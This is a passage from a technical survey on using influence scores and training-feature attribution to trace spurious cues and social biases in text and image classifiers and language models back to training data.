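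| Method | Ratings found in IMDB (%) | Overlapping word found for HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| PMI (word–label statistic) | 20.0 | – |
| Gradient saliency on the test review | 64.0 | – |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 78.0 | – |
| Relative influence alone | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| Relative influence + gradient | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| Relative influence + integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |
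| Relative influence + word classifier | 48.0 | – |
| Similarity + gradient | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Similarity + integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| Similarity + word classifier | 99.0 | – |

"Relative influence alone" treats every token in an influential example as equally important. It never put a rating in the top five, presumably because common words fill the list. Adding token gradients raised the success rate for this cue to 98%.

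The best combination depended on the cue. Among the four that Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried on both cues, relative influence with plain gradients did best on the ratings and worst on overlap, while similarity with integrated gradients did the reverse. Two of the six combinations also found fewer ratings than integrated gradients applied to the test review alone. An engineer who doesn't know the form of the cue can't tell which combination to use, and trying all of them produces several lists of suspicious tokens to check.

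For word overlap, token scores helped relative influence only a little, raising it from 32.0% to at most 39.5%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues attribute the advantage of similarity to better retrieval of training pairs. But in *An Empirical Comparison*, relative influence and similarity retrieved pairs with almost the same amount of overlap, so the difference may lie in the token scores instead. The test is also easier than discovering the cue. It counts a highlighted word as a success if the word occurs in both sentences, but a person would still have to notice, from many such pairs, that the repetition is the cue.

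PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated. Comparing its 20% with the 98% and 99% of the best combinations is unfair, because PMI uses only the training set and gives a single list of words. The 20% means that one of its top five words was a rating. The other methods also used test reviews, all of which contained ratings, so each review gave a method a new chance to find one. A related statistic, competency, had no ratings in its top five words but did have ratings in its top ten, a difference that hardly matters to a person scanning the list.

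These statistics can't show whether a model uses a word that correlates with the label, and because they count single words, they can't detect overlap.

### Question forms in BoolQ

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used TFA to look for previously unreported cues in BoolQ and in tweets labeled for hate speech. In BoolQ, they found the matching question forms seen earlier in the pair about veterinary medicine and basil. To check this pattern, they trained the word classifier on the ten most and ten least influential training examples for each test question containing the word "same". For half of these questions, "same" was among the ten words with the largest weights.

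Unlike the edit that reversed the correct answer, changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X and Y the same?" leaves the answer as it was, but it still changed 10% of the predictions. Together, the two edits show much more directly than the influence scores do that the model was not following the meaning of the question.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that the question form doesn't correlate with either answer in BoolQ, so it doesn't meet their definition of an artifact. TFA found a weakness in how the model processes questions, but not a spurious cue in the sense used here.

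### The user study

The results on IMDB count a rating as found if it appears in a list, whether or not a person would recognize it as a cue. In the study with nine graduate students described earlier, Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether people do, and they included TFA alongside the two separate methods. They planted three kinds of cues in film reviews, so that the cue predicted the sentiment in the training data but not in the test data:

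- **Adjectives.** They inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", into positive reviews.
- **First names.** They replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common ones, such as Jacob or Emma.
- **Pronouns.** They left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and changed the others to "they", "them" or "their".

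Each student did three tasks, each with a different kind of cue and a different attribution method, with cues and methods paired at random. In each task, the student saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and could type in new text to see what the model predicted.

| What the students saw | Cues identified | Average inputs tried | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
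| Saliency on the misclassified reviews | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with saliency (TFA) | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Highlighting the tokens made the training reviews far more useful. The advantage of TFA over saliency on the misclassified reviews is less certain, since only nine people used each method and each person used it on only one kind of cue. People also spent about two minutes longer with TFA and tried more inputs, so some of the difference may come from testing more ideas rather than better ones.

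The students also had an easier task than an engineer would, because they knew that the data contained a cue and that it consisted of specific words associated with a sentiment. They still missed more than half of the planted cues.

### Token scores in language models

A classifier has one label per training text, so its loss doesn't divide naturally among the tokens. A language model's loss is a sum over tokens, and so is its gradient. Grosse and colleagues used this in 2023 to divide a text's influence among its tokens. If g_{z,t} is the part of the gradient that comes from position t, then

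s(z) = Σ_t g_valᵀ H⁻¹ g_{z,t}.

The terms of this sum are the token scores. The division also works in practice with methods that need less computation. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a software library for data attribution whose token scores for gradient dot products, K-FAC and EK-FAC add up to the score of the whole text.

A token's score doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token, because both factors of a layer's gradient depend on other positions. The layer's input carries information from all earlier tokens, and the gradient at its output carries information from all later predictions. If a model collects the content of a sentence at the period, the period's score may reflect the influence of the whole sentence.

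Highlights also tend to fall one token early, because the model predicts each token from the position before it. When Grosse and colleagues looked for training texts that led a model to name George Washington as the first president, the highlighted word was often the one before "George", such as "President". They found the highlights useful for locating the important part of a long text, but learned little from the sign of an individual token's score.

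They considered asking instead how the trained model would change if one token were missing. They could remove a token as a prediction target by dropping its term from the loss, but they found no satisfactory way to remove it as an input and settled for setting its embedding to zero.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) measures how training on a generated text changes the model's loss on its training texts, rather than the reverse. The method makes two copies of the model, then trains one for ten steps to make the generated text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. A training text counts as influential if its loss differs greatly between the copies. Each token in that text is scored by the absolute difference in its log-probability between the two copies.

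For small updates, this is closely related to the influence formula. Moving the parameters by αF⁻¹g_val in each direction gives two models whose losses on a token differ by about 2α g_valᵀF⁻¹∇ℓ_t, where F approximates the curvature and ℓ_t is the loss on that token alone. This difference is an influence score for a single prediction, so the highlight falls on the predicted word and not on the word before it. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the score doesn't show whether the token made the generated text more or less likely.

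Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts and on books. They took one training step on the ten highest-ranked texts and measured the change in the probability of the generated text. For Wikipedia, the probability changed by 78% with their method, 57% with the keyword search BM25 and 9% with random texts. For four passages generated by the book model, they also removed the top-ranked training texts and retrained the model. Its loss on those passages rose more than when they removed the texts chosen by the other methods.

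Both tests concern whole texts rather than individual tokens. In one case, the model described ancient Rome as "centered on the city of Rome", and the method highlighted the same phrase in a training text. Such matches are encouraging, but Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the highlighted tokens caused anything.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither the curvature matrix nor a choice of direction. It repeatedly nudges the trained parameters with a mixture of training steps and random noise, recording the loss on every token each time. If the losses on two tokens tend to rise and fall together, learning one probably helps with the other. The same recorded losses give a score for every pairing of a training token with a test token. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters,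 the method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". But it was less accurate than EK-FAC at predicting the results of retraining a small language model on subsets of its data.

### Why averaging over a document hides the evidence

Token scores can also improve the ranking of whole documents. The loss on a document is usually an average over its tokens, so if five of its 500 tokens state a fact, they supply 1% of the terms. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied this by fine-tuning a language model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents they had written, so they knew which documents an attribution method should find.

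If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them ranked in the top N. As N increased from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that imitated the test question's wording but concerned other functions lowered TRAK's recall almost to zero.

They then changed the scores in two ways. They averaged only the highest token scores in each document, for example the top ten, and they replaced each training token's ordinary loss with its negative log-odds. As with the log-odds target for classifiers, this removes the factor 1 − p from the gradient, where p is the probability the model gives the token. Once a model has learned a fact, p is close to 1 for the tokens that state it, so the ordinary loss gives a gradient close to zero for the very tokens the researcher is looking for. The table shows the recall of gradient dot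 products in one test that used 50 documents per fact and included the imitation documents.

| Loss for the training tokens | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six attribution methods and all the invented datasets, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports a similar loss of token-level signal in reinforcement learning, where the signal was found at a trigger token but not in the gradient of the whole response.

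The changes helped less consistently on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts. There, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured the drop in its factual accuracy. Using the negative log-odds increased TRAK's largest drop from 8% to 40%. Keeping only the top ten tokens then changed the results for the other methods by at most six points, sometimes for the worse.

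A score based on the log-odds no longer strictly estimates the effect of removing one document, because the model trains on the ordinary loss. But it may be better for choosing many documents to remove together. When many documents state the same fact, removing any one of them has little effect, as with the aligned examples in the ridge model. The log-odds give more weight to such well-learned examples, so they may also help find spurious cues, but Yu and colleagues tested only facts.

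Keeping only the top tokens should suit a cue like "8/10", which occupies a few tokens in a long review, but is less likely to suit word overlap, which involves many tokens in both sentences. Among the invented facts, the best number of tokens to keep was larger for rules that depended on an object's attributes than for the simple functions. Yu and colleagues could see this because they knew the right documents, but an engineer looking for an unknown cue would have to choose the number without knowing them.

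## Demographic and dialect shortcuts in text

A text classifier can learn to treat a group's way of writing, or a mention of the group, as evidence for a label. For example, hate-speech classifiers trained on tweets associate African American English (AAE) with offensive language.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied dialect cues in DWMW17, a dataset of 24,783 tweets, of which crowdworkers had labeled 19,190 offensive, 1,430 hate speech and 4,163 neither. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using an existing statistical model of African American English (AAE) and "White-aligned" English that was trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". Dialect is a confounder here, like the hospital in the X-ray data, and the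 dialect's words and spellings are the cues.

The link probably comes from both how the tweets were collected and how they were labeled. DWMW17 contains tweets found by searching for terms from a hate-speech database. Some groups have reclaimed words that once insulted them, so these searches can also return harmless tweets. Workers labeling the tweets may then misread a dialect they don't know. "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday" in AAE, but a public toxicity detector scored the first at 95% and the second at 6%.

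To test how information about dialect and race affects labels, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets. Workers given no information about dialect judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33.1% when workers saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall may reflect workers' wish not to seem prejudiced.

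A classifier trained on DWMW17 learned the association. Of the tweets that workers had not labeled offensive, it called 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English offensive. Yet it was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), presumably because most AAE tweets in the dataset are labeled offensive. The bias also carried over to other tweets. The classifier gave tweets by self-identified African Americans an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by White authors. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic bias against AAE in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

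Unlike the correctly labeled knee X-rays, a harmless AAE tweet labeled "offensive" is mislabeled, and held-out tweets from the same dataset have the same kind of error. If an engineer uses those held-out tweets as the validation target, the training examples that taught the model the bias will look helpful. To avoid this, she would first need people who know the dialect to relabel the validation tweets.

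### Words and punctuation in the influential tweets

Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for cues in DWMW17 with training-feature attribution (TFA), which scores the tokens inside influential training examples. They trained BERT on 5,000 of the dataset's roughly 25,000 tweets and examined the model's errors on held-out tweets.

The researchers first read the influential training tweets without any highlighting. These tweets looked different for correct and incorrect predictions, but they could not find anything wrong with them. They then listed the top tokens by saliency on the misclassified tweets and by TFA, leaving out words from a hate-speech lexicon. To check the results, they masked each token in the tweets that contained it and counted how many predictions changed.

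| Token | Listed by saliency | Listed by TFA | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | No | Yes | 33.3% |
| you | Yes | Yes | 13.6% |
| the | Yes | No | 12.7% |
| is | No | Yes | 12.5% |
| . | Yes | No | 12.1% |
| : | Yes | No | 11.1% |
| @ | Yes | Yes | 10.5% |
| ! | No | Yes | 7.6% |
| & | Yes | No | 7.1% |
| trash | No | Yes | 5.0% |
| Random token | – | – | 1.8% |

Masking any of these tokens changed more predictions than masking a random one, so the model responds to them. Masking one of the six tokens found by TFA changed 13.8% of predictions on average, compared with 11.2% for the six found by plain saliency. TFA's advantage comes mostly from "white", without which its average falls to 9.8%.

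It is also unclear whether "white" is a spurious cue. TFA listed it next to "trash", and "white trash" is an insult, so the word may partly be a legitimate sign of offensive language. Similarly, "you" and "@" often show that a tweet is addressed to someone, as abusive tweets often are. The masking test counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show whether a token made the model more or less likely to predict toxicity.

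Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose this dataset because of the findings on AAE, but the method did not identify dialect as the cause of the bias. The ten tokens it found are words and punctuation, and none is specific to AAE. The paper illustrates TFA with a model that wrongly associates AAE with toxicity and misjudges "yo! that's sick", but the example is hypothetical.

Leaving out the lexicon may have made dialect harder to find. The AAE markers that Sap and colleagues linked to the toxic labels include profanity and a reclaimed slur, the kinds of words a hate-speech lexicon contains. A more direct test would estimate the dialect of every training tweet and check whether AAE tweets labeled offensive are unusually influential when the model wrongly flags a harmless AAE tweet. This test would require someone to suspect dialect beforehand.

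### Influence tuning

If the confounder is known, influence scores can also serve as a training signal. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) is based on the idea that a model that ignores a cue should learn equally from examples with and without it. For example, other harmless tweets should help the model classify a harmless tweet in African American English (AAE), but those in AAE should not help more than those in other dialects. If the AAE tweets help more, the model is probably using dialect.

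The method measures influence with gradient cosine and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a probe example from the training set.
2. Sample a few training examples, group A, with the same label and the same value of the cue as the probe.
3. Sample a few more, group B, with the same label but a different value of the cue.
4. Compute the influence loss, J = (average influence of A on the probe − average influence of B on the probe)².
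5. Update the model's parameters to reduce J.

Training alternates between steps that reduce J and ordinary steps that reduce the error on the labels. Because influence is computed from gradients, reducing J requires second derivatives. A version called **embedding tuning** avoids this by using only the final-layer weights for the shared label. The gradient for these weights is (p − 1)h, where p is the probability of the correct label and h is the model's internal representation of the text. The factor p − 1 cancels in the cosine, so influence becomes the cosine similarity between the two texts' representations.

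For example, suppose a model represents each text by two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the cue. The probe and group A are at (1, 2), and group B is at (1, −2), as in the ridge model. The cosine with the probe is 1 for group A and −0.6 for group B, so J is 1.6², or 2.56. If training shrinks the magnitude of the second number from 2 to 0.5, the cosine for group B rises to 0.6 and J falls to 0.16. J reaches zero when the representation no longer contains the cue.

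Han and Tsvetkov tested both versions with BERT on two artificial tasks. In TextLen, the model classifies sentences as short or long. Each sentence starts with the cue "Negative." or "Positive.", which matches the label 90% of the time in training and 50% in the test. In MSGS, the model judges whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the cue is whether the sentence starts with "the" or "a". This cue matches the label 99.7% of the time in training and two thirds in the test.

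The main baseline was adversarial training, which trains a second classifier to predict the cue from the model's representations and trains the representations to make that classifier fail. The table gives test accuracy in percent. In the last two rows, the method had the cue's value for only 5% of the training examples.

| Training method | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.00 | 75.33 |
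| Adversarial training | 78.44 | 83.41 |
| Influence tuning | 80.48 | 88.23 |
| Embedding tuning | 82.20 | 87.45 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, cue removed from the data | 84.96 | – |
| Influence tuning, cue known for 5% | 78.24 | 81.74 |
| Embedding tuning, cue known for 5% | 78.84 | 84.90 |

On TextLen, influence tuning closed half of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and training without the cue. The gap in influence between groups A and B also shrank, from 0.093 to 0.035. Each round of influence tuning brought the influence gap close to zero, but the ordinary training steps then partly restored it because the cue still helped predict the training labels.

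The comparisons on MSGS are less certain. Influence tuning did better when it was given the cue's value for half of the examples (93.57%) than for all of them, so differences of a few points may be noise. The averages for runs given only some of the cue values also exclude runs that failed to fit the training data. Han and Tsvetkov state that both versions still beat the baselines with cue values for 5% to 20% of the examples, but influence tuning with 5% did slightly worse than adversarial training on both tasks.

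They suggest using the method against gender and racial bias in toxicity detection but did not test it for that purpose. The method would need dialect labels for at least some of the tweets. It also would not correct the tweets' toxicity labels, so the ordinary training steps would keep teaching the model that harmless AAE tweets are offensive.

### Tracing social bias in language models

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) traced a planted gender bias in language models to individual training examples. They started with 10,000 short biographies, each paired with the person's occupation, and added 150 gender-biased pairs. After fine-tuning two models on the data, they collected biased answers to 50 prompts and ranked the training pairs by the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of the biased answers. They then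 removed the top 100 pairs and retrained the models.

Bias was the share of male physicians whose occupation the model correctly identified from their biographies, minus the same share for female physicians. A baseline test removed 100 pairs using Ada3, a general-purpose tool that compares texts by meaning.

| Training data | Biased pairs among the 100 removed | Gender gap, Llama-3-8B | Gender gap, Gemma-2-9B |
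|---|---|---|---|
| Without the planted bias | – | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| With the planted bias | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| After removal by Ada3 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| After removal by gradient cosine | 61 (Llama), 67 (Gemma) | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Biased pairs made up only 1.5% of the data, so finding 61 or 67 in the top 100 is far better than chance, but only moderately better than the 50 that Ada3 found. The effect on behavior is harder to interpret. Removing 67 biased pairs eliminated the added bias in Gemma even though 83 remained, while removing 61 hardly changed Llama. Removing 50 with Ada3 made Llama more biased. Pan and colleagues attribute this to Ada3 also removing useful examples, but differences between training runs could explain it too.

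*IF-GUIDE* (2025) found a similarly limited effect for toxic language in general. It used standard influence functions to choose which training data to remove, then retrained a small language model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%.

Min and colleagues looked for length bias and sycophancy in preference data for reward models, but not for demographic bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models handle African American language worse and that such language is sparse in the preference datasets, which it suggests may be one reason. If so, attribution may have little to flag, because it can only rank examples that are in the data, and deleting some of them would not supply the missing ones.

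Bias from pretraining may be spread across too many documents for deleting them to be practical. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 saved versions of language models on sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype. In the model OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. This preference was stronger for stereotypes whose words often occur together in the training text. This correlation does not identify the responsible documents, but it suggests that there may be a vast number of them, each with a tiny effect.

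Yahia and colleagues also compared models trained with and without entire sources of text. Leaving out Reddit reduced gender bias on both benchmarks, but it reduced racial bias on one and increased it on the other.

Word counts can also fail to explain a bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined stories that the model OLMo 3 wrote about people with a given occupation and education. The stories overrepresented women relative to the American workforce, except in heavily male-dominated occupations, and each stage of training after pretraining strengthened this tendency. The fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female than male words, which is too small a surplus to explain the effect, according to the paper. Researchers could use influence scores to test whether some of the fine-tuning texts contribute to the bias far out of proportion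 to their number.

### Searching the data without influence scores

UNMASK, the method from Ravuru and Srivastava, starts from patterns in the data instead of the model's errors. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads 5,000 training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that checks whether a text has the pattern.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, both in one part of the data and in a part held back for confirmation.
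3. The rewriting test described earlier removes each pattern from a sample of texts. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, UNMASK concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.
4. The same lines of code sort the training data into groups for debiasing.

On CivilComments, a collection of about 269,000 online comments with toxicity labels, the first step produced 1,695 candidates, which the method narrowed to ten. Six contained words for demographic groups, and together they covered six of the eight identities that the dataset's creators had marked (Black, White, Christian, Muslim, LGBTQ and other religions), but not "male" or "female". A seventh was about social issues such as racism and sexism. The remaining three were interjections, derogatory terms and frequent use of "you", a word that Pezeshkpour and colleagues had also found in the tweets.

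A simpler search that ranked single words by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the label would have missed the identities, because the ten highest-ranked words were all insults.

Removing the patterns lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by between 24 and 67 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the model responds to the edits, but not that every pattern is a spurious cue. The largest fall came from removing derogatory terms such as "idiot". These terms often make a comment toxic, so the prediction should change if removing them makes the comment less toxic. By default, UNMASK removes all the patterns in a comment together, so the edits for identity words may also have removed other patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit for each pattern. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT relied on nine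 of the ten patterns, all except interjections.

In a control on movie reviews, UNMASK found many sentiment words that predicted the label, but none passed the causal test, which depends heavily on how the reviews are edited. A sentiment classifier surely uses such words, so the rewritten reviews probably expressed the same sentiment in other words.

 

The groups from step 4 were about as useful for debiasing as human labels. With BERT, DFR on these groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points. An earlier study that used hand-labeled groups had reached 70.1%. UNMASK's advantage over simpler searches depended on the debiasing method. With one alternative to DFR, worst-group accuracy was 69.3% for groups based on PMI and only 66.0% for those from UNMASK. In that case, UNMASK made the classifier wrongly flag fewer harmless comments about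 all eight identities but miss more toxic ones.

UNMASK doesn't need a validation set of errors, and it gives engineers a readable rule they can test. But it doesn't show which training examples led the model to use a pattern, or whether a few of them caused most of the harm. Influence scores are meant to show both, though they require a suitable validation target and a separate test, such as masking, of whether the model relies on the pattern.

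UNMASK is also limited to patterns that a line of code can check. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot detect biases of topic or style. It might find individual AAE spellings in the tweets, but the dialect as a whole combines vocabulary, spelling and grammar. An engineer could add Sap and colleagues' dialect estimates as another pattern to test, but only if she already suspected dialect.

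## Locating the responsible region in training images

When Bacha and George adapted training-feature attribution (TFA) to images, they drew the scores as a heatmap over each influential training image. A person then has to recognize what the bright region shows. They used heatmaps because a list of high-scoring pixels can't suggest a cue the way a list of high-scoring tokens can. A word like "white" means something on its own, but a red pixel could belong to a hospital tag, a barn or a bird, depending on the pixels around it. Counting how often each pixel position scores highly doesn't help much either, since the same position shows something different in every photograph.

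### From an image's score to a heatmap

The method has three steps:

1. Rank the training images by gradient cosine against one test image. Bacha and George also tried influence functions, but these often returned outliers.
2. Take a training image near the top or bottom of the ranking and compute the derivative of its score with respect to each pixel.
3. Repeat step 2 on noisy copies of the training image and average the results, a technique called SmoothGrad.

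If S(x, x_test) is the gradient cosine between a training image x and the test image, and ε₁ to ε_n are samples of random noise, the heatmap is

M(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇ₓ S(x + ε_k, x_test).

The averaging is needed because a network's gradients can change sharply when an image changes imperceptibly, which makes a single map look noisy. Bacha and George averaged over 50 noisy copies in their main experiments, with noise set to 10% of the pixel range. They acknowledge that some of what they average away may reflect real features of the model. Koh and Liang computed pixel derivatives of influence in 2017, but they used them to poison training data, not to explain predictions.

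The heatmap depends on the test image as well as the training image. For a training photograph with both a person and a dog, Bacha and George found that the heatmap was brightest on whichever of the two the test image showed. In another example, a network misclassified a sheep as a dog. One of the two most harmful training images was a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep. The other contained both a dog and a sheep, and its heatmap highlighted the dog.

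### A cue that the test image lacks

Bacha and George planted a spurious cue by adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. They left the validation and test images unchanged. They then fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to recognize sheep by the square, so it often classified sheep in the test images as cows.

Grad-CAM is a common saliency method that produces a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. On a test image of one of these sheep, it mainly highlighted the sheep, which doesn't help explain why the network was wrong. For the same image, TFA identified sheep with the square as the most influential training images, and its heatmap for the top one highlighted the square instead of the animal.

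As with the knee images that lack a tag, no saliency map of this test image could have shown the cue. Some methods might highlight the bottom right corner, since the network is sensitive to changes there, but a person would see only background.

The ridge model from earlier sections shows the same difference numerically. The test example, (1, 0) with label 1, has the core feature but lacks the cue, and it is compared with an aligned training example, (1, 2). The table lists each gradient multiplied by the value of the feature, a common measure of how much the feature contributes.

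| What the gradient explains | Core feature | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the test example | 0.790 | 0 |
| Gradient cosine of the training example | +0.358 | −0.358 |

The cue contributes nothing to the test prediction because its value in the test example is zero. In the training example, the cue counts as much as the core feature, with a negative sign because it makes the two examples less alike.

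However, the second row would be the same if the model gave the cue no weight. In a linear model, the sizes of the prediction errors cancel out of the cosine, which then compares only the inputs. A deep network's gradients also depend on the features it has learned, so its heatmaps may reflect what it relies on, but an experiment is needed to confirm this.

Ordinary saliency on a training image of a sheep with the square would probably highlight the square too, though Bacha and George did not try this. TFA adds a way to choose which training images to look at, starting from an error. This matters little if most images of a class carry the cue, since almost any of them would show it, but it could matter a lot if only a few do.

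For the knee network, TFA would thus be most useful when the network classifies an arthritic knee without the hospital tag as healthy. If it classifies a healthy knee with the tag as arthritic, ordinary saliency might reveal the tag, because the tag is in the image being classified.

### Keeping only the highlighted pixels

The sheep heatmap is a single example, so Bacha and George also tested whether highlighted pixels matter in general. They trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and held out the other 10%. For each of 50 test images, they selected the 20 most helpful held-out images, which gave 1,000 pairs. They kept the most salient pixels of each helpful image and replaced the rest with the dataset's average color. They then trained the network for one step on the modified image and measured the change in the loss on the test image. As a control, they repeated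 this with the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

| Pixels kept | Change in loss, random pixels | Change in loss, most salient pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
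| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The salient pixels lowered the loss more than random pixels did at every level up to 60%. At 70%, the two selections overlapped so much that the difference was no longer significant.

The largest difference, at 20%, is hard to interpret because slightly more than half of it comes from the random pixels raising the loss rather than the salient ones lowering it. Random pixels scattered over a flat background look unlike anything the network has seen, whereas smoothed heatmaps tend to select connected areas that may preserve part of an object. Keeping a random connected area would have been a fairer control. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they were computed as if the 1,000 pairs were independent, although each test image appears in 20 of them.

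The test also uses only one extra training step, on images the network had never trained on. It shows which pixels would help the network in further training, and these may differ from the pixels it has already learned from. Checking whether the network learned from the highlighted regions would require erasing them from the original training images and retraining from scratch.

### Changing how often the square appears

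A second experiment comes closer to testing whether the heatmaps track a network's reliance on a cue. Bacha and George took three CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, ships and automobiles) and put a colored square in the lower right corner of some of the dog images in the training set. They trained a new network at each of 17 settings, with the share of dog images containing the square ranging from 0% to 100%. To measure reliance, they added the square to test images of ships.

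As the square became more common, the networks classified more of these ships as dogs. Accuracy on dogs without the square held up until nearly all the training dogs had one.

For each setting, Bacha and George then found the ten most harmful training images for each of five altered ships and computed the heatmaps. They measured localization as the share of the most salient 10% of pixels that fell inside the square. This share rose with the frequency of the square, as expected if the heatmaps reflect reliance.

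Five test images per setting is a very small sample, though. When more training dogs have the square, more of the ten retrieved images are also likely to have it, which could explain part of the rise in the average even if the heatmaps become no better at finding the square. Reporting the share only for retrieved images with the square would separate this effect from any improvement in the heatmaps.

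The measure's maximum also depends on the size of the square. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the top 10% is about 102 pixels, and a square of 6 by 6 pixels could contain at most 35% of them.

The altered ship images contained the square, so ordinary saliency could also have found it. TFA's main advantage is that it can find a cue that the test image lacks, and this experiment doesn't measure how well it does that.

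Both experiments used an easily recognized cue, a solid square that was always in the same corner. A hospital tag is similarly easy to recognize, but background blur would be easy to miss even in a highlighted region. Zech and colleagues found differences between hospitals in most regions of an X-ray, which would probably produce a heatmap with no clear focus. A person might wrongly conclude from such a heatmap that the network uses the whole joint.

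### Coarse and unreliable heatmaps

The heatmaps also depend on the type of network. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles, here 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each into a list of numbers. Bacha and George found that the tiles were visible in its heatmaps, which were often nearly uniform within each tile. If a heatmap is uniform within each tile, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has only 196 distinguishable regions, so a small tag could be hard to separate from the anatomy next to it.

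In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) propose a way to improve ordinary saliency maps for vision transformers. Apart from a constant, each layer multiplies its input X by a matrix L(X) that depends on X. The layer's derivative is therefore the sum of L(X), which is what the layer does to this input, and a term for how L would change if X changed. The second term can be large and unstable, so they drop it. They then compute maps for many slightly shifted and rotated copies of the image, realign the maps and average them. The tile grid stays fixed while the image moves, so the pattern it leaves in the maps tends to average out.

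This gives finer maps of a class score, but it doesn't apply directly to TFA, because TFA computes a cosine between two gradients, which is not a matrix multiplied by the input.

Even for ordinary predictions, saliency is imprecise. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks, using 1,000 photographs. For six of the methods, it measured how much of the saliency fell inside the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18, and no combination of method and network exceeded 0.60. SmoothGrad scored 0.46 on a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and 0.40 on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Some of the saliency outside the object may be correct, since networks also use backgrounds. The best method on one network was often not the best on another, so an engineer can't rely on a method just because it worked on a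 different one.

Saliency maps can also look convincing when they are meaningless. Bacha and George cite earlier work in which some methods produced similar maps even after researchers randomized the network's weights. Gradient cosine had passed such a test as a score for whole images, but Bacha and George do not report the test for their heatmaps.

### Other links between regions and training data

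*DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) produces two heatmaps, one for the test image and one for a training image. The method replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose output is a sum of contributions from individual training images. The contribution of image i is λ_i (f_i · f_test), where f_i and f_test are the two images' representations in the second-to-last layer and λ_i is a learned weight. The method then traces each contribution back through the network to the pixels of both images.

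In one example, a network correctly recognized a wolf even though the wolf's eyes and snout made that answer less likely. The paired heatmaps traced the effect of these features to training images of foxes with similar faces.

However, this method may miss a cue that is absent from the test image. If a number in the representation encodes the hospital tag and is zero for a test image without the tag, it adds nothing to the product, so the tag may not show up in the training heatmap.

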